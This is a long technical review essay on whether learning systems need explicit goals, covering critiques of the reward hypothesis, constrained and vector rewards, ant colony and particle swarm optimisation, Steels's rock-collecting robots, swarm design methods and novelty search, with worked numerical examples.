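Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that two of the axioms fail for living things. They reject completeness because organisms in different niches can't be ranked on a single scale. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, survive in different ways, and in their view there is no fact about which way is better. They also argue that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and replicate, which they describe as a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. They conclude that no scalar reward (a single number) can represent this goal.

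Evolution indeed doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers, but completeness is a condition on preferences, and evolution doesn't have any. The lack of a ranking across species doesn't show that a particular grasshopper, or a robot's designer, has a goal that leaves outcomes unranked. A pass-or-fail condition also completely ranks individual histories, though crudely, since all the histories that pass are tied. A reward of 1 for surviving the season and 0 for dying would express this ranking. The objection works better as an argument that evolution is not itself a reward maximiser, which matters for search methods that copy it.

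Human values provide a stronger case. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, there may be no common measure that would settle whether happiness or justice matters more. In a discussion Hadi organised about the paper, Alison Gopnik mentioned Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose obligation to his family and drive to paint don't fit on one scale.

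A defender of the axiom could say that Gauguin was indifferent between the two lives. If he was, the offer of a slightly better studio should make him choose painting. If the offer leaves him just as torn as before, he has not ranked the two lives at all, so completeness fails.

Someone in this position still has to act, and so does an agent acting for them. The designer of that agent's reward function has to specify how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, even though the person has no such rate.

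In the same discussion, Michael DeWeese defended reward by arguing that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as eating an apple and walking on a beach. Apparent violations of the axioms might then come from the shortcuts that limited brains take. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence against a single currency, including a study in which individual dopamine neurons encoded different, feature-specific prediction errors. Even if a common currency exists, it would explain how people manage to choose, but it wouldn't show that they had a complete ranking beforehand.

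### A limit that no reward can express

Hamidi and Deacon's objection to independence is harder to answer. They concede that having many drives doesn't defeat the reward hypothesis, because a formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. If each drive's importance depends on circumstances, the designer can include those circumstances in the state. The difficulty comes from drives that set a limit.

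Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its daily risk of death at or below 2%. It has three options, and it can also toss a coin each morning to choose between two of them. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Expected food | Risk of death | Within the budget? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 10 | 4% | No |
| Grazing | 3 | 1% | Yes |
| Hiding | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin toss: foraging or hiding | 5 | 2% | Yes |
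| Coin toss: grazing or hiding | 1.5 | 0.5% | Yes |

The animal prefers grazing to foraging, because foraging exceeds the budget. Of the two coin tosses, it prefers the one with foraging, because both are within the budget and that one yields more food. Mixing each option with the same chance of hiding has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

A designer might try to reproduce this by penalising risk, setting the reward to the food minus k times the risk in percentage points. Grazing beats foraging only if 3 − k is greater than 10 − 4k, so k must be more than 7/3. The coin toss with foraging beats the one with grazing only if 5 − 2k is greater than 1.5 − 0.5k, so k must be less than 7/3. No value of k satisfies both conditions.

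Changing the formula won't help, because with any scalar reward, the expected value of a coin toss between two options is the average of their values. If grazing has a higher value than foraging, then a coin toss between grazing and hiding must have a higher expected value than one between foraging and hiding.

The same goal also breaks continuity. The animal ranks grazing first, hiding second and foraging last. Suppose it forages on some days and grazes on the rest. If it forages on no more than a third of days, the average risk stays within the 2% budget, and the mix is better than hiding because it provides food. Above a third, the mix exceeds the budget and is worse than hiding. The mix therefore goes from better than hiding to worse without ever being exactly as good.

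The best policy is to forage on a third of days and graze on the rest, which yields about 5.33 food at a risk of 2%. Hamidi and Deacon point out that when a goal includes a limit, the only optimal policy may be a random one, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one optimal policy without randomness. With a penalty of exactly 7/3 per percentage point of risk, foraging every day, grazing every day and every mix of the two have the same expected reward, 2/3, so the animal would have no reason to choose the mix that provides the most food within its limit.

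Bowling and colleagues constructed a more abstract example with the same structure, so this objection is consistent with their theorem. It concerns a type of purpose that does not meet the theorem's conditions.

It is less clear that animals have purposes of this type. The reversal occurs because the limit applies to a probability, which mixing in a safe option can lower. Many biological limits apply instead to what actually happens. An animal's temperature has to stay below a lethal level today, and a cool day tomorrow won't make up for overheating. A reward function can handle that limit if the state includes temperature and the reward drops sharply when it gets too high. An animal might also avoid risk because dying would mean losing future food. It would then weigh risk against other outcomes rather than keep it below a fixed limit, and its preferences would satisfy independence.

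People do set limits on probabilities, though. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose a regulator allows it at most one crash per million trips. The record of one safe trip could look the same whether the chance of a crash was one in a million or one in a thousand. A reward calculated from that record would then be the same in both cases, even if the taxi had a perfect memory.

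Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in that both options replace an 89% chance of £1 million with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence therefore requires people to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. A person who cares a great deal about certainty might stand by both choices, though some would call the combination a mistake.

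### Richer goals are still goals

The reward hypothesis is therefore false if it covers every purpose that someone could coherently describe. The foraging goal is clear enough that the best policy for it can be calculated, but no expected scalar reward represents it.

Researchers already have other ways to write down such goals. Abel and Ho list several that can express more than a Markov reward, including constrained goals, like the risk budget; lexicographic goals, which put one aim strictly before another, as when the taxi designer won't trade any safety for speed; and satisficing goals, which ask for a good enough outcome. Another option is a vector reward, which gives the agent several numbers at each step instead of one. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that vector rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply to Silver and colleagues,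 also discusses vector rewards.

All of these are explicit goals when a designer writes them down. For the foraging agent, somebody has to specify what counts as food, what counts as risk, and why the limit is 2% rather than 3%. A vector reward needs a further rule for choosing between a policy that provides more food and one that is safer. A designer who replaces a scalar reward with one of these usually has to specify more.

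A theory can even make goals more fundamental than rewards. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a preference over distributions of experience, and uses it to determine which differences in the world an agent needs to represent. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes there as equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. The framework has no separate reward function, but it depends on goals more heavily than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

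The failure of the reward hypothesis is therefore a good reason to write some goals in a language more expressive than rewards, but it gives little support to the strong claim that self-organisation could make explicit goals unnecessary.

Incomplete preferences are a partial exception, because a designer could deliberately leave some outcomes unranked. But something would still have to determine what the agent does, such as chance, its early experience or a default in the learning algorithm. An accident of training could therefore decide the part of the goal that the designer left unwritten.

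### Learning without a finish line

Abel and colleagues criticise three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning, though they admit the word is harsher than they intend. The first is that researchers have a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. The second is that researchers treat learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which learning can stop. The third is the reward hypothesis. Abel and colleagues want to abandon the first two entirely, but on the third they ask only that researchers recognise the limits of scalar rewards and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

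They suggest treating learning as adaptation rather than as finding a solution. An agent usually learns backgammon by playing a vast number of games until it plays well enough, and then its developers can switch learning off. An adaptive agent would keep improving for as long as it ran. According to Hadi, Abel compared this contrast to James Carse's distinction between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play to keep playing.

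This sounds closer to an agent without a goal, but "improving" implies a standard. Abel and colleagues leave open how to evaluate an agent when there is no solution to compare it with. Hadi considers adaptation the least developed part of their case and asks what the agent should adapt to, over what timescale, and whether its behaviour, its internal representations or both should change.

Abel offered the discussion group four meanings of adaptation: having a special learning mechanism, changing behaviour meaningfully because of experience, reducing uncertainty, and getting better at a task. The last requires a task, and therefore a goal. Changing behaviour doesn't require a goal, but a robot that walked worse after every fall could meet that definition. Reducing uncertainty is more promising, though it becomes an explicit goal once a designer turns it into a score for the agent to improve.

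Hadi's own suggestion runs into the same problem. He proposed that a system adapts when it begins to reflect the statistics of its environment. For example, natural scenes contain more vertical and horizontal lines than slanted ones, and the visual cortex has more neurons that respond to vertical and horizontal lines. Hadi added that a formal version of this idea starts to look like a cross-entropy objective, the kind of prediction loss that developers use to pre-train language models. In this case, making adaptation precise enough to build would produce another loss function.

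An agent that never stops adapting can also have an ordinary reward. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) consider agents in a world far too complex for them to represent fully. Such an agent can't settle on a final policy, because it has to keep deciding what to remember and what to discard. It also can't return to an earlier situation to try something else, so averaging its total reward over repeated attempts is not a sensible way to evaluate it. Elelimy and colleagues propose a measure called deviation regret, which judges the agent on the situations it actually encounters instead of against an ideal sequence of actions that it could never have carried out. They still assume that the agent's goal satisfies all five axioms, so the agent has a reward function like any other, and its goal stays fixed even though it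 never finishes learning.

Hamidi and Deacon's definition of adaptation departs further from reward. It combines the usual improvement towards an objective with an evolutionary search for novelty, in which a behaviour has to be viable but doesn't have to beat the alternatives. The search for novelty has no score to maximise, although viability still determines which behaviours survive.

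## How do swarms solve problems without a leader?

An ant colony looks like better evidence for the strong claim than anything in reinforcement learning, because it does useful things that nobody specified and no ant represents. Biologists can explain much of how it does them, so we can check what engineers added when they turned ant behaviour into algorithms and robots.

### What self-organisation needs

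In a 1997 review of research on social insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues identify four ingredients of self-organisation: positive feedback, negative feedback, randomness and enough interactions.

Positive feedback makes small differences grow. On an ant trail, scent attracts ants, which add more scent. Negative feedback limits this growth. It can come from a shortage of ants, crowding at the food or the food running out, and in algorithms it is usually evaporation of the trail. Randomness supplies the differences that positive feedback amplifies, and an ant that loses the trail may find better food elsewhere. But a trail lasts only if enough ants find it before it fades.

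The effect of numbers is clearest in *Macrotermes* termites, which build pillars from soil pellets that give off an attractive scent. The termites follow the same rules whether there are few builders or many. If there are only a few, the scent disappears between visits and the pellets stay scattered. If there are more, any heap that reaches a critical size attracts termites, which add pellets until it grows into a pillar.

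Each insect senses only its immediate surroundings and may need to recognise very little in them. For example, Garnier and colleagues tested light-following robots that could not detect that they had reached a junction.

Self-organised systems are not necessarily adaptive, as the 1997 review points out, and natural selection has favoured the forms found in insects. For instance, it can change how quickly a trail scent evaporates, which affects how many ants the colony needs to maintain a trail. An artificial swarm needs some other way to tune such properties.

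### The double bridge

In the experiment by Goss and colleagues, a bridge with a short branch and a long one joined a nest of Argentine ants to a food source. The ants usually settled on the short branch because those that happened to take it got home first, so scent built up on it sooner.

*The Ant System* (Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni, 1996) isolates the effect of timing with a small calculation. In its example, 30 ants arrive at each end of a fork in every unit of time. The short branch takes one unit to cross and the long branch takes two. All the ants lay scent at the same rate, and it fades soon after the next group arrives. At first, 15 ants from each end enter each branch. One unit later, the entrance to the long branch has the scent of the 15 ants that went in, while the entrance to the short branch has the scent of 30, because 15 ants from the other end have already come out there.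 The next 30 ants therefore split 20 to 10 in favour of the short branch, on average, without any ant measuring the length of either branch.

Goss and colleagues also modelled how ants choose. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, give the formula for the probability that an ant takes branch 1:

p₁ = (m₁ + k)^h / ((m₁ + k)^h + (m₂ + k)^h)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, and k and h are constants. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for h fit the experiments well. If 10 ants have used branch 1 and 5 have used branch 2, the next ant takes branch 1 with a probability of 59%. After 100 and 50 ants, the probability is 75%, which is more than branch 1's two-thirds share of past traffic. Choices are therefore close to random at first, but later the busier branch attracts more than its share of ants.

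The same feedback can keep a colony on a longer path. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports results for a bridge with one branch twice as long as the other. In 14 experiments, both branches were open from the start, and the colony usually chose the short one. In another 18, the short branch was added 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony kept using the long one. The formula suggests why. If 200 ants had crossed the long branch before the short one opened, the first ant to face the choice would have about a 0.8% chance of taking the short one.

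A colony with an internal goal of shortening its journeys would have switched to the short branch. By Abel and Ho's standard, these ants are more like the rat that keeps going to where the water used to be. The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, does better because ants on the long branch often turn back when they detect that they are heading almost at right angles to their destination. Because each ant uses its own memory for direction as well as the trail, the colony systematically selects the short branch.

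Faster evaporation could also let a colony abandon an old trail, but Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz say that the scent of Argentine ants lasts too long for this. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, however, says that evaporation simplifies the trail networks between Argentine ant nests, because ants use roundabout routes less often and those trails fade first. Both accounts could be right if a network takes much longer to simplify than a bridge experiment lasts.

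### Ant colony optimisation

Ant colony optimisation is a family of algorithms that use artificial trails to search for good solutions. The usual test is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. In each round, simulated ants build complete tours, and they tend to choose links that have more artificial scent, or pheromone. When they have all finished, the program updates the pheromone τ (tau) on every link:

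τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Σ Q/L

The evaporation rate ρ (rho) is the fraction of the old pheromone that disappears. Each ant that used the link then adds Q/L, where L is the length of its whole tour and Q is a constant.

The double bridge is a simpler example. Suppose 10 ants choose between paths of length 1 and 2, in proportion to the pheromone on each. The evaporation rate is 0.5, Q is 1, and both trails start at 1. In the first round, five ants take each path. The short trail becomes 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 5.5, and the long trail becomes 0.5 × 1 + 5 × ½ = 3. The expected share of ants on the short path in the second round is 5.5/8.5, or about 65%. The later rounds below use average numbers of ants, which can be fractions.

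| Round | Share on the short path | Short trail afterwards | Long trail afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 5.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 65% | 9.22 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 74% | 12.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 80% | 14.03 | 2.45 |

Without evaporation, the share would grow more slowly, to 63%, 70% and 74%. Evaporation also lets the algorithm abandon an established path when a shorter one opens, which the Argentine ants failed to do. Suppose all 10 ants have used the long path until its trail settled at 10, and the short path then opens with a trail of 1. Only about 9% of the ants take the short path at first, but by the eighth round more than half do. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz report that computer scientists found they had to raise evaporation above biologically plausible rates.

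The most important change is in how pheromone is deposited. Real ants on the short branch have an advantage because they get home sooner. In the algorithm, all the ants deposit pheromone after the last one has finished, so finishing early has no effect. The program therefore has to measure each path and divide the deposit by its length. If every ant deposited 1 regardless of length, both trails in the example would become 5.5 and the expected share would stay at 50%. A real run would drift towards one path or the other by chance, as a colony does when its two branches are equally long.

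The algorithm therefore contains the objective that the ants lack. In Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle's formal statement of the method, the user must supply a set of possible solutions, any constraints on them, and an objective function to minimise. This function would be called an explicit goal in other agents, and the deposit rule uses it to select links.

In a 1996 paper, Dorigo and colleagues compared three rules for depositing pheromone. On a problem with 30 cities, ants that deposited pheromone according to the length of the whole tour found tours with an average length of 424.25 over ten runs. The average was 426.74 when ants deposited a fixed amount on every link, and 427.32 when the amount depended only on the length of each link. They attribute the difference to the fact that the other two rules do not use any measure of the final result.

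The difference is less than 1%, probably because the ants in all three versions also preferred nearby cities. At the settings that worked best, a city twice as far away had only 1/32 of the weight. The program therefore still contained the objective, even when the deposit didn't depend on tour length.

Later ant algorithms resemble real colonies even less. In two of the most successful, MAX–MIN Ant System and Ant Colony System, only the ant with the best tour lays pheromone at the end of a round. The program has to compare all the tours to find that ant, and a real colony has nothing that could make this comparison.

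Ant colony routing in communications networks is closer to what real ants do. Small software agents travel through the network and strengthen the routes they used, adding more strength when they were delayed less. Each agent measures the delay on its own journey, so nothing has to compare complete routes. But the designers still chose delay as the measure, because they wanted messages to arrive quickly.

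### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation also came from simulations of animals, in this case flocks of birds searching for corn. James Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Russell Eberhart, an electrical engineer, introduced it in 1995. The "particles" are candidate solutions that move through a space of possible answers. At each step, a particle at position x with velocity v updates both:

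v ← v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position the particle has found so far, and g is the best any of its neighbours has found. At each step the program draws new random numbers r₁ and r₂, which ranged from 0 to 2 in the early versions.

Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 3)², so the best answer is 3. A particle is at 10 with a velocity of 1. The best position it has found so far is 8, and the best its neighbours have found is 4. If both random numbers are 0.5, its new velocity is 1 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−6) = −3, and it moves to 7. The function is 16 at 7 and 25 at 8, so 7 becomes the particle's new best position.

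Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007) explain in *Particle swarm optimization* that a particle has almost no power to solve a problem by itself, and that progress depends on interaction. The method has counterparts to the ingredients of an ant colony. Good positions attract particles, random numbers vary their paths, and a form of friction keeps the search under control. Without a limit, velocities rise to unacceptable levels within a few steps, so a later version multiplies each new velocity by about 0.73.

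The objective is easier to find here than in ant colony optimisation, because the program evaluates the function at every particle's position in every round. Without those values, it could not determine p or g. If the function had the same value everywhere, no particle would replace its best position, and the swarm would keep swinging around its starting positions.

Ant colony and particle swarm optimisation support the weak claim about self-organisation. Many simple parts can share the work of a search, but people still have to specify what to search for.

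### Robots that collect rocks

A group of robots can work without any number to maximise. *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*, by Luc Steels, describes an early simulation of robots collecting rock samples on a distant planet. The robots have no map, the rocks lie in clusters at unknown places, and the samples have to be brought to a vehicle that will return to Earth. Steels argued against giving each robot a logical model of the world, partly because this would need several megabytes of memory and a computer the size of a powerful workstation. That objection is now obsolete, but his alternative, self-organisation, is still instructive.

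The vehicle emits a sound that gets weaker with distance, and each robot carries a supply of "crumbs" that it can drop and pick up. The main rules are:

- A robot with no rock picks up any rock it senses. A robot with a rock drops it on reaching the vehicle.
- A robot with no rock normally moves towards quieter places until it can't find one, then returns towards the sound. A robot with a rock always heads towards the sound.
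- A robot with a rock drops two crumbs at a time as it travels.
- A robot with no rock that senses crumbs picks one up and moves towards the highest concentration of them.
- A robot that senses an obstacle turns in a random direction.

When a robot finds a cluster of rocks, it leaves a trail of crumbs on the way back. Other robots follow the trail, pick up rocks and strengthen it on their return. Robots heading out to the cluster remove crumbs, but more slowly than loaded robots lay them. When the rocks run out, no robot lays new crumbs and the trail disappears. The robots' direction of travel is also a side effect, which Steels attributes to crumbs being more plentiful near the rocks.

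Steels ran simulations with 100 samples and between 8 and 256 robots. With eight robots, random wandering took about 30,000 time steps to collect the samples. Adding the sound reduced this to about 25,000, and adding the crumbs reduced it to about 2,500. In one run with 16 robots, after the group had collected about 17 samples, finding another took little longer than walking to it. Most of the remaining wasted time was spent searching for the first sample.

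No robot has a plan for the group or any representation of how many rocks are left. But Steels began with a written objective, listed criteria such as robustness and low communication, and described the structure that should appear. It was a path that forms when there are rocks, strengthens itself and vanishes when the rocks are gone. Then he chose rules that would produce it. The numbers two and one in those rules make trails build up faster than they break down. The robots have no explicit goal because Steels had already worked out what they should do to meet his.

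The sound is also not self-organised. It resembles the scent of a termite queen, which spreads around her and causes workers to build walls where its concentration is within a certain range. In their 1997 review, Bonabeau and colleagues classify this scent as a template rather than as self-organisation, because it sets the pattern in advance. Steels's robots similarly depend on a single vehicle to guide them home, and he acknowledges that losing it would be fatal to the mission.

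### From a wanted result to local rules

Steels could work out suitable rules by hand because the task was simple. In general, as Kaiser (2022) describes in *The Predicting Swarm*, the user of a robot swarm specifies what the whole swarm should do, but the designer can only program individual robots. The swarm's behaviour then depends on interactions that are hard to predict. Methods exist for particular kinds of task, but Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) say in *Show me what you want* that no principled method works for all of them.

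One response is to automate the design. A program generates many possible controllers, tests each in simulation, and keeps and varies those with the best results. It needs a fitness function to decide which results are best, so this method reintroduces an explicit goal and its problems. In Kaiser's example, a designer wants robots to avoid obstacles and rewards every time step without a collision. The search will most likely produce a robot that stands still.

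Rewarding only the finished task can also leave the search without direction, if none of the random first controllers achieves anything. A designer can instead reward steps that seem likely to lead to a solution, but this may exclude solutions the designer didn't think of. Kaiser's alternative is to select controllers that come with accurate predictions of a robot's sensor readings, whatever the task.

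Gharbi and colleagues tried to remove the need to write a fitness function. Their method, Demo-Cho, starts from examples of where the robots should end up. It describes each example by the robots' distances from coloured areas of the floor and from one another. It then looks for weights on these distances that distinguish the examples from the results its controllers have produced so far, and uses the weights as a reward function. A second program searches for a controller that earns a high reward, and the cycle repeats.

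Researchers tested the design method Demo-Cho on four missions with 20 small wheeled robots in an arena of about five square metres. The robots had to gather in a black circle, gather in one of two circles of different colours, enter a shelter open on one side, or spread out while avoiding three forbidden areas. Each mission lasted three minutes. For each, the researchers supplied five examples of the robots' final positions and ran the design process ten times. They compared Demo-Cho with two methods that received the original objective function: Chocolate, which combines ready-made behaviours, and EvoStick, which evolves a neural network.

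In simulation, all three methods did about equally well, even though two of the objective functions also rewarded robots for arriving early, which a picture of final positions can't show. But Demo-Cho used 500,000 simulation runs for each design, 50 times as many as the others. Every method's controllers did worse on real robots than in simulation. Demo-Cho still did about as well as Chocolate on all four missions, and both clearly beat EvoStick on the mission with two circles.

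Demo-Cho makes it easier to specify a goal, because arranging robots in a picture requires less mathematics than writing a function. The swarm still has a goal, because people supply the examples as a target, and the program turns them into a reward function that it uses to select controllers. The method only works for missions that a final arrangement can describe, so a user couldn't use it to specify a patrol that never ends.

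### What simple swarms do well and badly

Swarms can often use extra members without extra planning. Steels's robots needed no new rules when their number rose from 8 to 256, and the time to collect the rock samples fell from about 2,500 steps to just under 1,000. But 32 times as many robots finished only about two and a half times as fast. Once a trail exists, each robot still has to walk to the rocks and back.

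The loss of a member also matters less when no member has a unique role. Steels argued that his group of robots would slow down as members failed but would keep working even with one left. This follows from the rules, although his experiments compared groups of different sizes and didn't remove robots during a run. Swarms can also reassign work. Bonabeau and colleagues describe a method for a truck factory in which each paint booth specialises in one colour but takes on another when demand for it is high enough, much as an ant that usually forages may start to nurse the young.

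Searching in several places at once helps when conditions change. When a two-minute surge in traffic overloaded a simulated communications network, AntNet, an ant colony routing algorithm, delivered as much data as the best competing algorithm, and with much shorter delays. AntNet keeps alternative routes available, so it can strengthen one quickly when the usual route is congested. This result is from 1998 and is weak evidence of how AntNet would compare with current routing methods.

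A swarm's parallel search doesn't always outperform other methods. On the 30-city problem, the 1996 ant algorithm found tours with an average length of 420.4, measured in whole-number distances. Tabu search, which improves a solution step by step and temporarily forbids recent moves, averaged 420.6 in the same computing time. Ant colony optimisation does relatively badly on problems generated uniformly at random. It works by finding pieces that many good solutions share, and it can't distinguish between pieces when many are equally likely to belong to a good solution.

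Swarms can also get stuck in local optima, as the Argentine ants on the long branch did. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. In ant colony optimisation, giving too much weight to pheromone can lead every ant to repeat the same mediocre tour, which ends the search. Particle swarms have a similar problem when every particle uses the best position found by the whole swarm. If each particle exchanges information with only two others, the swarm converges more slowly but is less likely to settle too early, because different groups can explore different regions.

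Another weakness is the lack of a global view. Van Aardt and Marwala note that when every agent pursues a local goal, the group can get stuck or fail even if each agent does its part. They also note that the stability and security of multi-agent systems are difficult to evaluate. Redirecting a swarm during a mission would also be hard, because changing one robot's rule may have little effect on the group or an unexpected one.

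Swarms also seem to struggle with tasks that have a fixed order of steps. In *Multi-agent systems and decentralized artificial superintelligence*, Ponomarev and Voronkov (2017) say that swarms are poor at planning and at sequential tasks, but their paper proposes a blockchain project and doesn't test this. The claim is too general, since even the *Paralastor* wasp builds its funnel in five stages without a plan.

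Swarms have difficulty following steps in order when nothing nearby indicates that a step is complete. Suppose Steels's robots had to collect every red rock before touching a blue one. A robot next to a blue rock would need information about whether any red rocks remained on the site, which no crumb trail could provide. The designer would have to add a source of information about the whole site, such as a shared count or a signal from the vehicle.

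## Can evolution-like search do without an objective?

Engineers who copied ants had to write an objective into their algorithms, partly because natural selection had already tuned the ants. A more ambitious approach is to copy natural selection itself, which produced ant colonies and human intelligence without anyone specifying an objective for either.

### The argument from evolution

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general argument that natural evolution innovates without a final objective. Technology, mathematics and art do the same, since no single fixed goal guides any of them as a whole. A search can apparently produce something as complex as a brain without measuring its progress towards one.

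By the same argument, such a measure can also do harm. Suppose somebody had bred single-celled organisms for intelligence by giving each one a reasoning test. All of them would have scored zero, so the test would have given the breeder no reason to keep the ones whose descendants later developed nerve cells. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, this problem gets worse as objectives become more ambitious.

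Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but this is weak evidence about how often such a process succeeds, because anyone who considers the question lives on a planet where it succeeded.

It is also unclear which part of evolution an engineer should copy. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, review a controversial view among biologists that selection is not the main reason life became more complex. Stephen Jay Gould, for example, argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs to reproduce, so random drift could only spread upwards from there. Strong selection might slow the growth of complexity by removing currently worse forms that could lead to better ones. Lehman and Stanley therefore copy the accumulation of new forms, whereas Zare's RECLAIM framework copies selection by survival.

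### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley studied deceptive problems, where a reasonable-looking fitness function leads the search into dead ends. Their main example was a simulated robot in a maze, controlled by a neural network, whose fitness was its closeness to the goal. In the hard version, some dead ends run towards the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. A search that keeps the robots nearest to the goal ends up with a population stuck in dead ends and discards the robots that have started along the real route.

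Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a score for being different:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μ_k are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. The function dist measures how much two behaviours differ. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops.

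Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 10 metres is 1 metre from its nearest neighbour and 7 metres from the next, so it scores 4. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores only 0.5. The same behaviour scores less when it is no longer new. Once the archive contains the robot at 10 metres, the next robot to stop there scores 0.5, because its nearest neighbours are now 0 and 1 metres away.

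Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. Early in the search, a controller can score well by falling over in a new way. Once the archive contains most ways to fall, a controller has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. The controllers that novelty search produced walked significantly further than those evolved under a fitness function for walking.

In the hard maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Fitness-based search succeeded in 3 runs and random selection in 4, so selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In an easier maze, both novelty search and fitness-based search succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

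Lehman and Stanley removed the objective from the selection of robots, but the goal was still present in these experiments. Each robot had sensors that indicated the direction of the goal, and the program ended the search when a robot had stopped within five units of it.

Later researchers tried harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) introduced a method that rewards robots for stopping far from where the program predicted. The program sorts the stopping places of the previous two generations into clusters and extends each cluster's movement in a straight line. If the centre of a cluster moved from 10 metres to 14, for example, the program predicts 18. A robot's score is its distance from the nearest prediction or predictions.

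Objective search solved the hardest maze in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48 and surprise search in 67. For the next hardest maze, the counts were 0, 85 and 99. Surprise search may do better because it can return to places that robots have visited before, but Gravina and colleagues say they lack evidence for any particular explanation.

These counts exaggerate the advantage one could expect in an ordinary maze, because the researchers designed the mazes to be deceptive and tuned the settings of novelty search and surprise search for each one. They also tested all the methods with fixed settings on 60 computer-generated mazes. Novelty search had more successes than objective search in 40% of these mazes and fewer in 15%. Surprise search had more in 56% and fewer in 5%. Ignoring the objective helped more often than it hurt, but in many mazes it made no difference to the number of successes.

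### Novelty is also a score

Novelty search maximises a number, as Lehman and Stanley acknowledge. Zare objects that it only replaces one objective, task performance, with another, behavioural novelty. The objection is fair, because the novelty formula ranks candidates as a fitness function does, and a person wrote it. Unlike an ordinary fitness function, though, it doesn't refer to the place the robot should reach, and the behaviours that score well keep changing.

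One response is to let novelty arise from the environment. Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, scattered rewards called sugars at random over a maze and gave each one to the first agent that reached it, so agents that followed others found none left. This method, Sugar Search, needs no archive and no comparison between behaviours. It solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs, compared with 23 for novelty search and 0 for fitness-based search.

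The method Herel and colleagues used also works best with a sugar on every pixel of the map. An agent's score is then the number of places it reaches before any other agent, which is very close to a measure of novelty. The method moves the selection criterion from a formula about behaviours into the layout of the maze, where it looks less like a score but still determines which agents survive.

### Who decides what counts as new?

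A robot can do something new in endless ways, most of them useless. It might stop at a new place, face a new direction or trace a new path. Someone has to choose which differences count, and *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that the choice takes prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

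Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give the example of a robot in a maze. The place where the robot stops is a good description of its behaviour because it reflects how well the robot can navigate. The direction it finally faces is a bad description, since a robot could face every possible direction by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

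Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search with a poor description of behaviour. They described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as identical. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39, although the formula for novelty was the same. A designer can therefore build much of what they know about a task into the search by choosing how to describe behaviour, even when the task isn't part of the score.

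A coarse description of behaviour can still work if it preserves the right differences. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search was about three times slower than without the grid but still did far better than fitness-based search. Each square groups places that are close together, whereas distance from the goal can group a dead end with a useful place on the other side of the maze.

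### Getting lost

According to *Novelty search*, a theoretical analysis of the method, novelty search eventually behaves like a random search that covers the space of behaviours uniformly. This is much better than trying random neural networks, most of which make a robot do the same few things. But it could be hopeless in a large space. If two features describe a behaviour and each has 50 possible values, a uniform random search takes 2,500 tries on average to find a particular combination. With six such features, it takes about 15.6 billion.

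In an apparent counterexample, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path, which requires 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. One reason is that a robot can't jump between distant positions, so it can follow far fewer paths than 400 independent numbers would allow. Another is that the program starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours come before chaotic ones.

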